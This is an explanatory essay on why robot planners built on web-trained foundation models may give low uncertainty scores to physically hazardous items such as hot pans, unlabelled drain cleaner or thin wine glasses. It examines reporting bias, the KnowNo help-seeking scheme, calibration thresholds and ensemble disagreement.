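# Why robot planners trained on web data can treat physically unfamiliar situations as familiar

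## Asking for help in new situations, and the argument that web training prevents it

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, mostly text, images and video from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that training, before developers adapt the model to a robot. Earlier robots learned from small datasets made for one task at a time, which limited their use elsewhere, as Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). A robot that uses a foundation model can take an instruction such as "clear the stove" in a kitchen its makers never saw.

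A robot working in a kitchen will encounter things that nobody prepared it for, so designers want it to recognise when a situation is new and then stop or ask a person. One objection is that web training prevents this, because the model has already encountered almost everything in a kitchen through text and pictures. It therefore treats nothing as new, even objects the robot has never touched.

### The planner and the action model

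Many current robots use two models. The planner, which is a language model or a vision-language model that also takes in images, chooses the robot's next step in words, such as "pick up the pan". The action model, or vision-language-action model, turns that instruction and camera images into motor commands.

Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a recent example. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls it "a high-level brain for robots". It talks with the user, splits a task into steps, and follows a video feed to judge whether each step has worked. It outputs text, and whichever action model the developer has connected handles the movement. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the action model that the company released on the same day in July 2026 can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered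 hand. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes its successor, released in November, as more dexterous and more reliable.

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the action model as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of a short run of future movements $A_t$ given the current observation $o_t$. The observation contains camera images, the instruction, and readings of the robot's own joints and posture. It has no entry for the temperature of a pan or the liquid in a bottle.

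Not all systems have this division. Some action models use a single network to write out a subtask in text and then act on it. General-purpose models can also serve as the planner. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. The entry used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent had solved some tasks that the team's own action model could not.

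The two models learn from very different material. The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists the training data of the general Gemini 3.5 model plus datasets of "embodied reasoning" tasks, which concern space, time and physical action. For the general data, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists public web documents, code, photographs, diagrams, speech, sound effects and video.

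An action model also usually starts from a vision-language model trained on web data. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks, often with a person steering the robot remotely. These collections are growing fast. RT-1, a forerunner of today's action models, learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data used to train π0, an action model from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of one robot working day and night. Robot datasets have historically been several orders of magnitude smaller than the web data used to train vision-language models, and there is no comparable archive of robot activity that anyone can download.

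### Why designers want a robot that asks

Robot safety used to mean keeping the machine out of dangerous physical states, such as a collision or too much force on a person's arm. Engineers can describe such states mathematically and design a controller that avoids them. Housework brings hazards that depend on what the objects are and what will happen to them next. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the examples of mixing bleach with ammonia, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They conclude that nobody can list the long tail of such constraints.

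If a robot can detect that a situation is outside the range it can handle, it can ask for help, and the designer does not have to list every such situation, including the blueberry, in advance. Developers now test for this ability directly. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures, among other things, whether a planner predicts that a task is impossible and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain.

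Much of this work falls to the planner. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a smaller action model, reports limited generalisation to tasks outside the training distribution and recommends pairing action models with an embodied-reasoning model that handles high-level safety. So the component expected to recognise trouble is also the one trained on the most web data.

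### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a threshold

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more relevant data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity and would not. Suppose a user says "bring me the glass" and two glasses stand on the table. No amount of training would reveal which one the user meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, though the robot can resolve it by asking. If the robot has never gripped anything as thin as the glass in front of it, the uncertainty about whether the grip will hold is epistemic, and a few hundred attempts with similar glasses would reduce it. A well-designed robot should ask in both cases, but only the second involves novelty.

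Engineers usually describe novel inputs as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of the term. They describe two broad ways of detecting such inputs. One compares the input with the training data, for instance by its distance from earlier examples inside the network's internal representation. The other estimates confidence from the model's own predictions, or from the disagreement among several models trained separately. A known weakness of the second method is that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

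Either route yields an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the model may be wrong. Such a score, or a distance, serves as a novelty signal when the robot uses it to decide when to stop or ask for help. The designer picks a threshold $\tau$, and the robot asks for help whenever the signal $u(x)$ for an input $x$ exceeds $\tau$. Firoozi and colleagues describe KnowNo, an early system of this general type, in which a robot that follows spoken or written instructions asks a person to resolve its uncertainty.

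If $\tau$ is too high, the robot carries on when it should ask for help, and if it is too low, the robot asks about even the most routine objects. Sinha and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that excessive deferral can overwhelm the people who answer and defeat the purpose of having a robot.

Changing the threshold, however, cannot fix a signal that ranks situations in the wrong order. If a harmless but odd-looking garlic press scored 0.7 and a dangerously hot pan scored 0.1, for example, any threshold low enough to stop the robot at the pan would also stop it at the garlic press and at everything else that scored above 0.1.

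### From missing experience to a missing alarm

Roboticists noticed early that language models had only read about the physical world. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* that a significant weakness of language models is that they "lack real-world experience", since they had never interacted with an environment and observed the outcome of what they proposed. In their example, a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner. That is a reasonable written answer, but it doesn't help a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot use one.

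Their system, SayCan, supplied the missing experience from outside the language model. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description. For each skill, the language model gave the probability that the description was a sensible next step for the instruction. A separate value function, which the team trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), estimated the probability that the skill would succeed in the present scene. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities and ran the skill with the highest product. In an example that again uses invented numbers, there has been a spill and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for good sense but only 0.1 for feasibility, for a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so SayCan would run that skill.

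On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, this grounding nearly doubled performance over versions without it. But the value functions estimated success at completing the skill, and the menu covered only 17 objects, far fewer than the language model could name.

SayCan's language model worked from text alone, so the paper's 2022 description doesn't fully fit newer planners. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, sees the room and can check on video whether its last step failed. But it gets that feedback only after the arm has moved, which may be too late if the step was to grip something fragile.

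According to this argument, web pretraining also makes an unfamiliar image a less reliable cue for a robot to ask for help. An older robot arm, trained from scratch on objects in a laboratory, had handled the objects it saw in training. An unfamiliar image was therefore a fair, if imperfect, sign of an unfamiliar physical task. Web pretraining separates seeing from handling, because a model can now see an object in a million photographs without any robot having touched it.

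Sinha and colleagues identify a related difficulty in their discussion of how a robot might "know when it doesn't know". Developers rarely have access to the data behind the pretrained models they build on, and training several copies of such a model to compare their answers is too expensive. Even with access, developers would find it hard to reason about the training distribution because there is so much data. Sinha and colleagues ask what "out-of-distribution" could mean when the training data is the internet. They treat this as an open problem of definition and measurement, and propose no answer. The argument that follows goes further by predicting the direction of the error.

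1. Web data covers nearly every household object.
2. The robot's uncertainty scores reflect familiarity with that data.
3. The data holds little interaction experience.
4. So the scores stay low where physical experience is missing.

"Familiarity" here means how strongly a model's internal state represents an object or name as one seen in training, whether or not the model has the relevant facts about it. "Interaction experience" means recorded data on what physically happened when a robot acted on an object. For example, a photograph of a wine glass adds to familiarity, while a record of a robot's grip force on a glass up to the moment it cracked is interaction experience.

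The argument depends mostly on its premise about scores. Familiarity must dominate the score, not merely influence it, so that a well-known object lowers the score even when the model lacks the one fact that matters for safety. If the score rose whenever such a fact was missing, the argument would fail, however many photographs the web contained. The choice of reference data, the data against which the robot judges an input familiar or new, matters for the same reason.

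The argument is about whether the confidence score that triggers a robot's stop changes when a danger such as a chemical burn becomes possible. The score may not change even if the planner can write an accurate page on chemical burns. In that case the failure won't be visible in the log, which will record high confidence on a routine job, just as it would if the confidence were justified.

### Three household cases

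We will test each step with three ordinary objects. Each has a hidden physical state, a property that determines whether an action is safe but may not be visible in an image.

The first is an unlabelled bottle of drain cleaner, clear plastic and half full, on a kitchen counter that a user has asked the robot to tidy. From the camera image, the liquid could be water, vinegar, or a caustic product that burns skin and eyes. The robot might put the bottle beside the drinks or empty it into a sink where someone is washing vegetables. The web has plenty of text about drain cleaner, but that text helps only if something connects it to this bottle. The robot's hardware also limits what it can detect. Sinha and colleagues give the example of spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect before serving it.

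The next example is a pan just out of the oven. It looks the same at 20°C as at 200°C, and the robot is told to hand it to someone or set it on a plastic tray. The heat may not damage the metal gripper, so the robot gets no warning from its own body. More photographs of pans would not reveal this pan's temperature, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that has only the present image. A thermometer would resolve it, and memory might too if the robot had watched the pan leave the oven, but Kadam and Parsa note that most action models take in only the current moment.

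The thin wine glass differs from both because the image reveals a good deal. A planner can recognise the glass and write that it breaks easily, but the image doesn't show the narrow range of force between letting the glass slip and cracking it. "Pick up the wine glass" may be the correct next step, and the robot may still crush the bowl. Sinha and colleagues describe the same kind of failure with a bag of chips, where the plan is right and the grasp succeeds but the chips break. A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain about the plan would never ask in these cases.

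## What web text and images record about objects, and what they leave out

The argument includes two claims about web data, that it covers nearly every household object and that it contains little experience of handling them. Both can be true of the same object. Someone who had never touched a wine glass could learn from the web what it is called, what it looks like from every side, what people drink from it, and that it cuts when it breaks. They would find much less about how hard to squeeze the stem or how a wet bowl slides between the fingers, and almost certainly nothing about what happens when a particular robot, with its own fingers and motors, closes its gripper on the bowl.

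Web text and images seem to cover objects well, including properties beyond their names and appearance. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xinnuo Xu (2026) took everyday objects from two large collections of robot recordings, 200 from one and 88 from the other. Xu gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only the objects' names, in pairs, and asked which was heavier, more fragile, and so on. Xu checked the model's judgements against human reference data. Accuracy was 0.97 for size, about 0.84 for mass and 0.81 for fragility, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now and has never handled objects, so what people have written and photographed must contain a good deal of information about weight and fragility.

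But these are facts about kinds of object. The three household cases show what else a robot may need.

| Object | What the web commonly records about the kind | What depends on this one item, now | What only handling would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain cleaner | Brand names, typical bottles, warnings about burns | The liquid in this unlabelled bottle | How a half-full bottle swings and pours in the gripper |
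| Oven pan | Shape, use, advice to wear oven gloves | Whether it left the oven a minute ago | Its pull on an outstretched arm, the slip of a greasy handle |
| Wine glass | Shape, use, the fact that it breaks easily | A hairline crack, a wet surface | The range of grip force between dropping and crushing it |

### Why people seldom write down what everyone can feel

The web contains little information about grip and slip, and the cause is known. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" about 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000 times. In a separate body of text, a program that extracts general facts found almost a million times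 that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen.

One partial explanation for what web text leaves out is the maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice: people say as much as the listener needs and omit what the listener already knows. People also prefer to write about what interests them. Some knowledge is rarely written down because everyone learned it before they could talk, by physically interacting with the world, such as the fact that you can't grab something that is out of reach.

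Reporting bias should leave web text about kitchens with fairly many accidents and little ordinary handling. People write posts and news items about bad burns from pans, but not about the thousand times someone tested a handle with a fingertip and found it cool. Text can also convey obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", from which a reader can infer that dropped glasses usually break.

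Language models partly make up for what text leaves out by generalising. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, a 2021 study of the language model BERT, describes earlier work by Shwartz and Choi as showing that pretrained models estimate common but unspoken actions and outcomes better than their predecessors did, though they also overestimate very rare ones. Pictures fill some of the remaining gaps. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours given to objects in text with their true colours, and on most measures the match was worst for objects that nearly always have a single colour. Nobody needs to write that a banana is yellow, but a photograph shows it anyway. Photographs can fill this gap for colour, but not for weight or heat.

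Captions bring reporting bias into image data too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched captions used to train vision-language models for words about position, number, negation and time. The words about time are the most relevant here because they describe what happens before and after the moment in the picture. In their example, someone who captions a photograph of a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball will fall, because it is too obvious. They estimate that only 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a web-scale collection, contain real temporal content.

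They then tested models trained on such captions by having them match an image to one of two descriptions, one set before an event and one after it. OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, scored between 52% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Across 32 versions, training with more data and computing power did not improve this score.

People often supply the missing information when asked for it, however. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs under an older dataset's instructions, 2 captions had temporal content. When they explicitly asked for such content, 44 did. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, whose training data is secret, scored 95% and 97% on the same before-and-after test. Reporting bias therefore describes what people write by default, and developers who know what is missing can collect it. Kamath and colleagues did not test weight, heat or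 force, and asking may not work for grip force, since few people could state how much force they use.

### How closely models match human experience of words

Another way to measure the gap is to ask models and people the same questions about the same words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The human answers came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as emotional arousal, value and concreteness, which involve no particular sense or movement. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. For example, they rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling and through actions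 of the torso.

Each model answered the same questions in four rounds. Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for features outside the senses and movement, 4 of 24 for sensory features, and 2 of 20 for motor features. All six of the sensory and motor comparisons with no evidence of a shortfall involved GPT-4.

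They also compared how models and people arrange words by similarity, so that "pasta" sits closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For OpenAI's models, agreement with people was slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, and much lower on motor features. For Google's models, agreement was much lower on both sensory and motor features than on non-sensorimotor ones, with no clear difference between sensory and motor.

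The pattern fits the argument, but it should be given less weight for several reasons. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now very old, and the ratings from the OpenAI models date from May and June 2023. Even then, GPT-4's averaged ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm, so it captured a good deal of how people rate these features. The models trained on images as well as text gained most on features related to vision, which include touch. The task is also a step removed from robotics, since a model could match the human rating of how much "cup" involves the hand without knowing how tightly to hold one.

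Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results are weak either because people rarely describe movement in words or because movement concepts depend on having a body. Their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Better data would help if the cause is rare description, though more text would not make up for the lack of a body.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) separate what a model can report when asked from what it brings up by itself. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, abstract words such as "justice" and "theory", and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into categories such as sensorimotor experience, emotion, social life and word association, and compared the mix for each word with the mix people produce.

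On 293 abstract nouns, the best model's free answers correlated with people's at 0.38, while the correlation between groups of people was an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 words and different categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead named the dimensions and asked for ratings, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words used in both kinds of task, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling in the ratings and 31.8% in the free answers.

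None of these words names a pan or a bottle, and the main shortfall was in emotion and inner states. Models mentioned sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, though often for different words. The study is therefore not direct evidence about kitchen hazards. If anything carries over to robots, it is the gap between the two tasks. A robot told to tidy a counter is like a model taking the free-answer test. Nobody has asked it how hot the pan might be, so its planner could have the right answer available and never produce it.

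### Knowing the kind and knowing the item

"Oven pans get hot" is knowledge of a kind. "This pan is hot" is about one item at one moment, and no quantity of the former adds up to the latter. A little probability shows why. Write $k$ for the kind of object, $x$ for the image and $s$ for the hidden physical state, here hot or cold. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid x, k) = \frac{P(x \mid s, k)\,P(s \mid k)}{P(x \mid k)}.$$

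If a hot pan and a cold pan look exactly alike, then $P(x \mid s, k)$ is the same for both states and equals $P(x \mid k)$. The two terms cancel, which leaves

$$P(s \mid x, k) = P(s \mid k).$$

The best estimate a model can make from the image is then the base rate. Suppose one pan in ten on a kitchen counter is hot. A perfect model would give every pan a 0.1 chance of being hot, including one that has just left the oven. More photographs and text could only improve the estimate of the base rate.

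More robot experience would have the same limit. A robot that had gripped a million pans would still need another observation, such as steam or an oven glove beside the pan, to tell a hot pan from a cold one that looks the same. Similarly, a label or a smell could identify a bottle's contents when experience with other bottles could not. "Missing interaction experience" is therefore a slightly inaccurate description of what the robot lacks with the pan and the bottle. It fits the wine glass much better, since practice on similar glasses carries over to the next one.

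Xinnuo Xu builds the same situation in a simulator. A milk carton weighs 31.7 g by default and 308.9 g once Xu adds the weight of its contents. The carton is sealed and opaque, so it looks the same at either weight. Even if GPT-4.1 correctly ranked milk cartons by weight among other kinds of object, it could not determine from the image which of these two cartons was shown. *PhysCaP* (2026) similarly describes vision-language models as giving roughly plausible masses for everyday objects but struggling with tasks that depend on hidden properties.

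### The claim that image-text training can never supply physical knowledge

Some researchers hold that the gap is one of principle. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*, split what an action model needs into two parts:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid z^{\text{sem}}, z^{\text{phys}})$$

Here $a_t$ is the robot's action at time $t$. The semantic part, $z^{\text{sem}}$, is what a vision-language model extracts from the image and the instruction: what the objects are, how they relate to one another, and what the user wants. The physical part, $z^{\text{phys}}$, consists of properties such as mass, friction and contact geometry. Under this definition, a capability is physical if the right action changes with these properties while the meaning of the scene stays the same, as when a robot lifts an empty carton and then a full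 one.

Chen and colleagues argue that current action models rest on an untested assumption that leaving out physical information, $z^{\text{phys}}$, would hardly change which actions the model chooses. If that were true, knowing what the scene means would be enough to choose the movement. They think the training data gives no reason to believe this. A captioned still image shows how things look and what people call them, but the training signal never includes the outcome of an action. Two objects can look identical and behave differently, and only force, contact and motion reveal the difference. They conclude that semantic information, $z^{\text{sem}}$, "cannot, in principle" encode $z^{\text{phys}}$, however large the model or the dataset.

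They are right about the state of one item, but that result already follows from the cancellation above, where the failure is traced to the input. A model trained only on robot contact would fail in the same way if its only input were the image.

Web text can record how kinds of object behave physically, because people often write about the outcomes of actions. A manual that says to let a pan cool for twenty minutes implies that touching it sooner is harmful, and an accident report may describe a burned hand. Xu's results also suggest that web data carries some of this information. Besides the name test, Xu trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read object properties from the internal activations of seven action models and of the vision-language models underneath them. In the action models, the probes could read mass and fragility only weakly from the part that represents the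 object's name, scoring 0.19 above chance for each, compared with 0.41 for the object's category. In the underlying vision-language models, before robot training, the scores were higher by 0.08 for mass and 0.10 for fragility. Image-text training must therefore have encoded some information about both properties, which robot training then weakened.

That evidence is limited because Xu's labels for mass and fragility came from GPT-4.1. The probes therefore show that the models share a written consensus about which things are heavy. That consensus is still information about $z^{\text{phys}}$. Chen and colleagues partly concede that text can carry such information when they propose better tests, with instructions such as "the heavier cup" that express in words a physical property an image can't show.

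The paper's conclusion is milder than the claim midway through it. The conclusion is that the assumption has not been refuted, only that existing tests could neither confirm nor reject it, because a success rate doesn't show whether a robot succeeded through its understanding of the scene or its handling of the object. That holds up well, as does a narrower version of the stronger claim. Text can rank a wine glass as more fragile than a mug, but it doesn't specify how many newtons a given gripper should apply to either.

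### What video adds

Chen and colleagues confine their argument to still images with text, but the general training data behind Google's planner already includes video and sound. Kadam and Parsa describe a second family of robot models, "world-action models", which start from a video model and predict future images and robot actions together. According to *DiT4DiT* (2026), ordinary action models rely almost entirely on still image-text pairs, and the hope is that a model that has learned to predict the next frames of internet video has also learned how things move. *Veo-Act* (2026) lists object permanence, continuity of motion and the rough dynamics of collisions as what such models acquire, but not temperature or grip force.

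Video can carry information about at least one property that isn't directly visible, which is mass. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) used laboratory clips of objects with measured masses between 0.1 g and 269.9 g. The study trained networks on internal features from V-JEPA 2, a model trained on unlabeled video, to pass short coded messages about the objects' masses. The messages alone were enough to place an object in the correct one of five mass ranges 69.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but they carried almost no information about its material. The mass result held after the study removed the part of mass that size predicts, so the features seem to reflect how objects move as well as how they look.

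Such clips reveal an object's weight because something is already happening to it. A robot deciding whether to touch a pan usually sees it standing still. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports a small qualitative test in which a video-trained model predicted that a heavy object would push a light one aside and that a light one would come to rest against a heavy one. The same passage notes that neither object's weight is observable from the input, so the model must infer it from appearance. That inference again relies on knowledge of kinds of objects. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), researchers adapted six video models to a hanging object under earthquake shaking. A model could learn a fairly complex law of motion from video alone and yet fail to make the object swing when starting from a single frame.

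Video models can ignore an object's hidden property even when the prompt states it. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) gave four video generators starting frames from robot recordings, with descriptions that contradicted appearances, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. Human judges found 47 of the 119 resulting videos physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. In the molasses case, all four generators produced videos in which the poured tea did not look thick.

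The total somewhat overstates the failure. One model, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the property, and its robot often barely moved, so the videos looked plausible but showed nothing about the property. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible videos ignored it. Milkey and colleagues also generated only one video per prompt and model. Still, half is a poor rate for systems given the answer in the prompt, and it suggests that they rely on how tea usually looks when it pours.

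The fact that video-based robots sometimes cope better with unfamiliar scenes is weak evidence that they have physical knowledge. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared robot policies built on different image and video generators while varying camera angle, background, lighting and sensor noise. A policy built on FLUX.2, an image-editing model, succeeded in 89.0% of trials on average, compared with 46.5% for one built on the video model Wan2.2. Policies built on other video models reached about 75%. None of these variations changes an object's weight or fragility, so the comparison does not show what video contributes to handling objects.

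Web video comes closest to recording how a wine glass is handled, since it shows people lifting glasses and occasionally breaking them. But it doesn't measure the force their fingers apply, and it shows human fingers rather than a robot's gripper.

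## How a planner's word predictions become an uncertainty score

A planner with no information about a pan's heat could still be safe if its uncertainty score rose whenever heat mattered. Whether that happens depends on how developers compute the score. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the robot's software must use those probabilities to decide whether to act or ask.

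### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), makes the decision in four steps.

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the user's instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which option is correct and records the probability of each letter as the next token.
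3. It discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks an option or stops the robot.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long description of a sensible step can score lower than a short description of a foolish one. Representing each step with a letter avoids this problem because every letter is a single token, however long the description it stands for.

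In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Microwaving the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and microwaving the metal one 0.41, while two options that put a bowl in a bin score 0.08 and 0.03. Only the two microwave options score above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the user meant, which also avoids a possible fire from microwaving the metal one.

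The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and marked the right option in each. For scenario $x_i$ with right option $y_i$, they computed

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the model gave the right option little chance. To keep the right option in a share $1-\epsilon$ of new scenarios, they sort the $N$ values and take $\hat q$, the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. The cut-off is $1-\hat q$. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest value, though in practice they tighten the target slightly to allow for an unlucky draw of examples. The resulting guarantee is an average over scenarios like the calibration examples, so a robot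 could meet a 95% target and still fail with every hot pan if hot pans made up 1% of its jobs.

The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were, but KnowNo still met its 85% target when using GPT-3.5. However, the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when the planner was Google's PaLM-2L.

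Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10–24% compared with methods that offer no guarantee. In a real office kitchen, it chose acceptable steps in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a target, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. A robot that never asked for help chose acceptable steps in 62% of trials.

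However, the robot completed only 76% of those kitchen tasks, so in about one trial in nine it had a good plan but failed to carry it out. These failures reflect the main limitation that Ren and colleagues name, which is that their guarantee assumes the text fully describes the objects and the robot can execute whatever step it chooses. For example, the text may not mention that a pan is hot, or the robot may be unable to handle a thin wine glass.

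### The same score for a hot pan and a cold one

Suppose a robot with this system has to clear a stove. In this invented example, "put the pan on the plastic tray" scores 0.91, "put the pan in the sink" 0.05, "let the pan cool first" 0.03 and "put the pan in the drawer" 0.01. The cut-off is 0.28, so only the first option passes, and the robot puts the pan on the tray without asking.

Now suppose the pan is at 220°C but looks the same, and the prompt is unchanged. The model computes its probabilities from the image and the prompt, so it produces the same four numbers and the robot again asks nothing. Repeated sampling would not help, because every sample comes from the same distribution.

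The 0.91 for moving the pan straight away may be accurate. If one pan in ten is hot, as in the earlier base-rate example, that action is right about nine times in ten. The planner is then close to perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, but those probabilities don't identify which pan will burn someone. A designer might reasonably decide that a 9% chance of a burn is too high. KnowNo's rule can't reflect that decision, because it counts a burned hand and a misplaced spoon each as one failure.

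Developers could include hot pans in the calibration examples. Suppose 40 of the 400 examples show a hot pan, the right option in those 40 is to let it cool, and the target is 95%. The cut-off depends on the 381st smallest $\kappa_i$. If the right options in the other 360 examples all scored above 0.03, that value comes from a hot-pan example, and the cut-off drops to 0.03. Three options pass, so the robot asks. But it also asks about cold pans and any other object for which a second option scores at least 0.03. Calibration can make the robot more cautious about pans in general, but it also leads to many needless questions.

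A more detailed prompt could improve the scores. If the description said that the pan left the oven a minute ago, "let the pan cool first" would probably score much higher, because the model could draw on what people have written about hot pans. The metal bowl example shows this effect, since its description included the word "metal". But an object detector that outputs only "bottle" gives the planner the same text for water and for drain cleaner.

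Rewording the prompt would not help with the wine glass, because none of the options mentions grip force. An uncertainty score for the grip would have to come from the action model.

### Later planners that use the scheme

Several later systems keep KnowNo's set of surviving options but change other parts of the method. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits the uncertainty into two scores. The perception score estimates the chance that the model has identified the objects correctly, and the decision score estimates the chance that the plan obeys a set of written rules. When the perception score is low, the robot looks again. In tests with real and simulated ground vehicles, the full system reduced the variability of the model's outputs by up to 40% and raised the chance of meeting the rules by up to 5%.

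A second look helps with a blurred or half-hidden object, but the pan is in clear view, and there is no reason to look again once the model has correctly identified it. A written rule about hot pans would take effect only if the system had information that this pan was hot.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, a robot that asks for help too often. It tests Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a simulated grid of keys, balls, boxes and doors. Before any extra training, the model gave high probability to a wrong action in every validation question. Calibration then set the cut-off so low that all six possible actions passed, and the robot asked for help at every step. Overconfidence therefore makes a robot ask constantly if the calibration examples reveal the problem, and keeps it from asking if they don't.

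Ordinary fine-tuning on correct plans reduced the share of steps where the planner asked a question to 12.7% at a 95% target. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any rival action that passes the cut-off alongside the correct one, which lowered the share to 9.7% with no loss of correct plans. The fine-tuned planner also stayed above its target in 80 scenarios with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, none of which appeared in its calibration data. This is some evidence that the method can work with unfamiliar objects, but only the names and layout had changed. A hydrant in a grid world is no harder to lift than a ball. In a real kitchen, the penalty could do harm. If most pans in training were cold, "let the pan cool first" would be a rival to the correct step, and training would lower its probability for hot pans that look the same.

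*CovNav* (2026) uses the set of surviving options to decide whether a navigating robot answers directly or switches to slower, deliberate reasoning. The paper also describes a follow-up to KnowNo that uses the size of the set to decide whether a robot should explore further before answering a question about its surroundings. For the pan, exploring is more promising because the robot might find an open oven, whereas longer reasoning about the same picture would give it no new information about the temperature.

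### Why a second model may agree with the first

The usual measure of disagreement among separately trained models, called an ensemble, is mutual information. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The difference is zero when all the models make the same prediction, however spread out that prediction is.

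In another invented example, two planners trained on the same web data give "put the pan on the tray" probabilities of 0.91 and 0.89, and all other options count as a single alternative. Their averaged prediction is 0.90, which has an entropy of 0.4690 bit, while their separate entropies average 0.4682 bit. The difference, 0.0008 bit, measures how much the planners disagree. If they had given 0.99 and 0.01, it would have been 0.92 bit. Neither planner has handled a pan, but in the first case the measure treats nearly all of the uncertainty as chance.

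Independently trained networks tend to disagree where their data doesn't determine the answer, so engineers treat disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Web text about kitchens mostly determines what people do next with a pan on a stove, so two models trained on it will give similar answers. The text doesn't determine how hot this pan is or how much force a particular gripper needs, but the planners don't predict either of these.

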